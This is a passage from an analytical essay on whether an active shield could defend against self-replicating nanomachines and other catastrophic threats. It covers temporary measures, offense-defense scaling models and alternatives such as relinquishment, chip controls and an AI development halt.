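Inspections, joint deployment and arguments over money all take years, and somebody could build a dangerous replicator in the meantime. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) quotes Bill Joy's view that the new technologies are too powerful to shield against "in the time frame of interest". Drexler accepted much of this, since he expected simpler replicators to come before any shield, but unlike Joy he thought temporary measures could protect people until a shield was ready.

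### Holding out until the shield is ready

Drexler's temporary measures were isolation, limited assemblers, sealed laboratories and secrecy. All of them work better against accidents than against people.

Isolation means keeping early replicators behind several walls, or in laboratories in space. Drexler expected this to be easy, because simple replicators would have no intelligence and nobody would have designed them to escape. But isolation offers little protection against a malicious insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an Army laboratory that researched anthrax defences.

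Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" is stricter than Drexler's limited assemblers. As Ray Kurzweil explains in a reply to Joy in Communications of the ACM, the machines would carry no instructions for copying themselves and would have to get them from a secure central server, so a stolen machine couldn't multiply unless the thief broke into the server or built a convincing fake one. A thief could also take the machine apart to learn how its makers built the hardest components.

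The risk of a leak grows with the number of sealed laboratories. Suppose each has a one in a million chance per year of leaking an unrestricted assembler. The chance of at least one leak in 20 years is about 2 per cent with 1,000 laboratories and about 86 per cent with 100,000. Opening the contests to hobbyists, as Drexler wanted, would probably get the shield finished sooner, but it would also make a leak more likely before the shield is ready.

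Secrecy has a poor record. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Spies helped, and so did knowing that a bomb would work. Destroying the records of the first assembler would not hide the fact that somebody had built one. In 2026 researchers are also publishing detailed accounts of the early steps towards atom-by-atom construction, so there is less left to hide.

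How much these weaknesses matter depends on how long the measures have to last. With a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, they would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years but an 88 per cent chance of lasting two and a half years. AI that sped up work on the shield could therefore do more good than stronger walls. But if the same AI helped thieves and rival designers enough to raise the yearly chance of failure to 25 per cent, the chance of lasting two and a half years would fall to about 49 per cent.

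A finished shield can also respond too late to a particular attack. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas describes attackers whose machines multiply in hiding, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. While the machines are multiplying, they also have to hide, whereas the defenders' machines can concentrate on fighting. Once the destruction starts, the defenders' only advantage that is still fully useful is their stockpile.

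By Freitas's formula, about 42 grams of microscopic machines could kill a person in one second, whereas one milligram would need about 60 years. The time falls with the square of the machines' mass, so a defence that detects them while they are still few has much more time to respond.

### Ten threats

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that a defence has to work against every weapon of mass destruction. They expect powerful AI to spread to many people, including terrorists who are willing to die. Threats of retaliation won't deter such terrorists, so defenders would have to block each weapon physically. They call this "a very strong requirement" and doubt that anyone can meet it, because some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

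Small chances of failure add up quickly. If there are ten independent threats and a shield has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Chance of stopping each threat | Chance of stopping all ten |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

A shield's average success rate is misleading when attackers can choose their weapon. A shield that stops nine threats 99.9 per cent of the time and the tenth half of the time has an average of about 95 per cent, but a well-informed attacker would use the tenth weapon and have an even chance of success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a similar point about power grids and water systems, where software can go unpatched for years or even decades and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have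 missed. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI doesn't.

The calculation does not fit most cyberattacks or many outbreaks, because it assumes that one miss is fatal and that nothing else can stop the attack. If a second, independent layer of defence catches 95 per cent of what gets past the first, the chance of stopping each threat rises to 99.75 per cent and the chance of stopping all ten to about 97.5 per cent. Defences against pathogens can be fairly independent, because a germicidal lamp and a vaccine work in different ways. A second layer is much harder to envisage against machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds, because the first layer's failure would leave so little time to respond.

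Barnett and Scher seem right that nobody should rely on defence alone. They also accept that defensive technology may avoid some risks even if it can't avoid all.

### Do attackers always win?

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens as attackers and defenders both spend more. It concludes that in several kinds of conflict, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later. More spending on both sides therefore doesn't always make matters worse, as it would if attacking were always cheaper than defending.

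Half a border wall is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so doubling spending to complete the wall much more than doubles the protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that didn't extend along the Belgian border. Cost was a significant reason for that gap, which Germany took advantage of in 1940.

Their model of secret software flaws makes this precise. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is

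A × (1 − D/N)

If the program has 1,000 flaws and both sides find the same number, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

At low spending, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so the number known only to the attacker grows. After the halfway point, the defender has found so many that few are left.

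Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers one route of attack can stop nearly everything that comes that way.
- With enough money, the defender can fully cover every route.
- With less money, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on any.

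Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Interceptors get in one another's way, so a defender can't surround a target with a solid wall of them. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its missile and the defender fires two at each. On average, four missiles out of 100 will get through, or 40 out of 1,000. As both sides grow in proportion, the number getting through rises without limit, which helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might favour either the attacker or the defender, because defensive drones can hover and coordinate. They leave pathogens to future work.

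An active shield's success depends on whether defenders can cover every route of attack. A forest has a finite number of cells, and Freitas calculated how many robots could inspect them all, so in that sense a shield could cover all the space it protects. But the robots also have to recognise what they find, and nobody knows how many kinds of weapon are possible. Inventors would keep adding new ones, as programmers keep adding new flaws to software. The model therefore gives more reason to expect a shield to stop a known replicator in a new place than an unknown replicator anywhere.

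Even a defender who benefits from more spending may not be safe enough. If defenders have fixed 990 of 1,000 flaws and an attacker has found 100 of the 1,000 at random, there is still about a 65 per cent chance that the attacker has found at least one of the ten left unfixed. An ordinary company can survive that, but a shield against extinction would have to find nearly all of those ten.

Later work also finds limits to the optimistic result. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that it depends on defenders spending the money, which many ordinary organisations don't. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI partly to undermine the defender's AI. An extra unit of spending may do more for the defender at first, but this advantage can shrink as defensive AI grows, because the attacker has more to undermine. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion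 of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that better AI may not be enough in some fields. For example, a very capable protein-prediction program might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues against speaking of a single balance. In one invented example, a country builds impenetrable walls against invasion. A hostile neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back. The walls remove that fear, so a defence that works perfectly against armies makes a biological attack more likely.

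### Alternatives to a shield

People who doubt that a shield can work propose several other ways to prevent a catastrophe. They have difficult requirements too.

| Approach | What it has to achieve | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Everyone who could do the dangerous research gives it up | One secret programme continues |
| Targeted moratorium | Nobody builds a free-living replicator | The few people who want one ignore the ban |
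| Control of key inputs | Attackers can't buy, make or replace something they need | The input becomes cheap or unnecessary |
| Defensive acceleration | Good defences are ready before each serious threat | Some threat has no good defence |
| Halt on advanced AI | Every state that could build it stops and can check the others | One state continues in secret |

Joy wanted relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". According to a news report on the website of IATP, a farm-policy institute, his precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. He thought verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. But Hughes notes that the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their programmes after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. One country's restraint did not produce the universal restraint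 that Joy's proposal requires, and a code of ethics would hardly have stopped a government that was breaking a treaty.

Kurzweil accepted giving up only narrow categories of technology, such as machines that can copy themselves in nature. He thought giving up whole fields would push them underground, to less responsible people, and would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer. Nanotechnology is also hard to ban as a field because it results from many separate efforts to make things smaller.

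Freitas's moratorium is much narrower. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records, it would cover only nonbiological replicators that forage for themselves, and would still allow software simulations. People would give up fairly little by obeying it, since hardly anyone has a good use for such machines, but it wouldn't restrain blackmailers or reckless hobbyists. One participant in Bradbury's mailing-list exchange thought in 2000 that it was premature because the publicity might lead to a ban on all nanotechnology.

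The moratorium, as Freitas worded it, would seem to forbid the contests in Drexler's plan, which would pit real replicators against real shields in sealed laboratories. A shield tested only in simulation would be much harder to trust. Exempting sealed laboratories from the ban would solve this, but the laboratories might leak.

Controlling key inputs depends less on people's goodwill, because it works even on those who want to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like uranium, by tracking shipments, preventing smuggling and building in features that report a chip's location. They also want companies to keep trained models secure, since a thief who copies a model doesn't need the chips used to train it.

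Chips are a weaker chokepoint than uranium, because better software can replace some of them. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that required 10,000 chips would require about ten a decade later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) also argue that rules based on training data and computing power become less effective as more progress comes from other sources. For example, developers can give a finished model more time to compute its answers or build better systems around it.

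Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in 2023. Governments and companies would put much more effort into technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines and secure software, instead of trying to stop dangerous technology. An active shield would be an extreme case, but most of the approach needs no armed worldwide system, so it avoids much of the danger of tyranny and war. Defensive acceleration still has to deal with the weapons that are easiest to make and hardest to stop. Barnett and Scher suggest strict controls on the supply chains for those technologies, which would require far more government involvement than defensive acceleration usually assumes. Combining the two looks better than using either alone, because supply controls are most valuable for weapons that are hard to defend against.

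Barnett and Scher prefer an Off Switch, in which states would build the technical and legal means to stop advanced AI development and at some point use them for a worldwide halt that might last decades. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt unrealistic, because militaries want the same abilities that would trigger it and no state could check whether the others had stopped. Building the means of checking first is meant to address this objection, but that is itself a large monitoring project. A halt on AI also would not prevent people from making a pathogen or a replicator without AI. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their proposal is "not a complete strategy".

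### Do bans hold back defenders first?

Kurzweil and Hughes share Freitas and Merkle's worry that bans would mainly slow the defenders. Hughes points out that a complete ban on research with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also hinder work on sensors, vaccines and antibiotics against them.

The ban lengthens the dangerous period if it delays the shield more than the weapon, and shortens it if it delays the weapon more. For example, delaying the shield by ten years and the weapon by five would add five years.

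The argument is strong for secret state programmes. The Soviet Union had its own scientists, factories and pathogens, so American restraint did little to slow it. Secrecy didn't make its work safe. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. But small groups depend much more on published methods and commercial equipment, so stopping open research might slow them more than it would slow a government laboratory working on defences under licence.

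A ban on weapons also doesn't have to ban defences. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research for protective purposes, and American work on vaccines continued under it. Most of Hughes's objection therefore applies to Joy's broad ban but not to a narrow one with licensed exceptions. But testing a defence may require making the weapon, so inspectors have to judge what a laboratory intends.

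### Impossible, costly or unlikely?

To show that a complete shield is impossible, a critic would have to identify an attack that no defence could stop. One possible example is vacuum decay, which some physicists have speculated could spread through empty space at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Sensors could give essentially no warning, because their signals would barely outrun the destruction. If people could ever trigger vacuum decay, the only possible defence would be to prevent them from doing so. Nobody has shown that any replicator or pathogen is unstoppable in this way.

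Most coverage problems instead make a shield expensive. In the missile example, firing four interceptors at each missile instead of two cuts the number that get through from 40 in 1,000 to fewer than two, but the defender must buy four interceptors for every missile the attacker adds. Similarly, raising the chance of stopping each of ten threats from 95 to 99.5 per cent means cutting the failure rate tenfold in ten fields at once. Enough money might achieve that in some fields, but probably not in biology with the tools now available.

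The timing problem makes a shield unlikely to succeed, but one could still work decades after the first assembler if the temporary measures held until then. Starting the slowest tests and measurements early would also improve its chances. Joy may have been right about the odds, but his claim was a forecast, and the assemblers he expected within about 20 years haven't arrived.

### What a partial shield could still do

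A shield with gaps can greatly reduce the total risk. Suppose each of ten threats has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an attack that would be fatal if nothing stopped it. Without a shield, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 65 per cent. A shield that covers only seven of the threats, and stops an attack from any of those 95 per cent of the time, lowers that chance to about 30 per cent.

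This assumes that attackers don't change their plans. If everyone who would have used one of the seven blocked weapons switched to one of the other three, the risk would still be 65 per cent. Partial shields are therefore most useful against accidents and natural outbreaks, where nobody is choosing a weapon, and against people with only one kind of expertise. A microbiologist who can't get past a screening system is unlikely to take up nuclear engineering. A hostile state, or an AI with many skills, could switch weapons much more easily.

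A partial shield could also prevent extinction without preventing a catastrophe. If clean air, stored food and strict quarantine protected a few islands from an engineered virus until there was a vaccine, humanity would survive even if the defence failed nearly everywhere else. Replicators that could live on soil and sunlight would be harder to outlast, because they would remain a threat after the stored food ran out.
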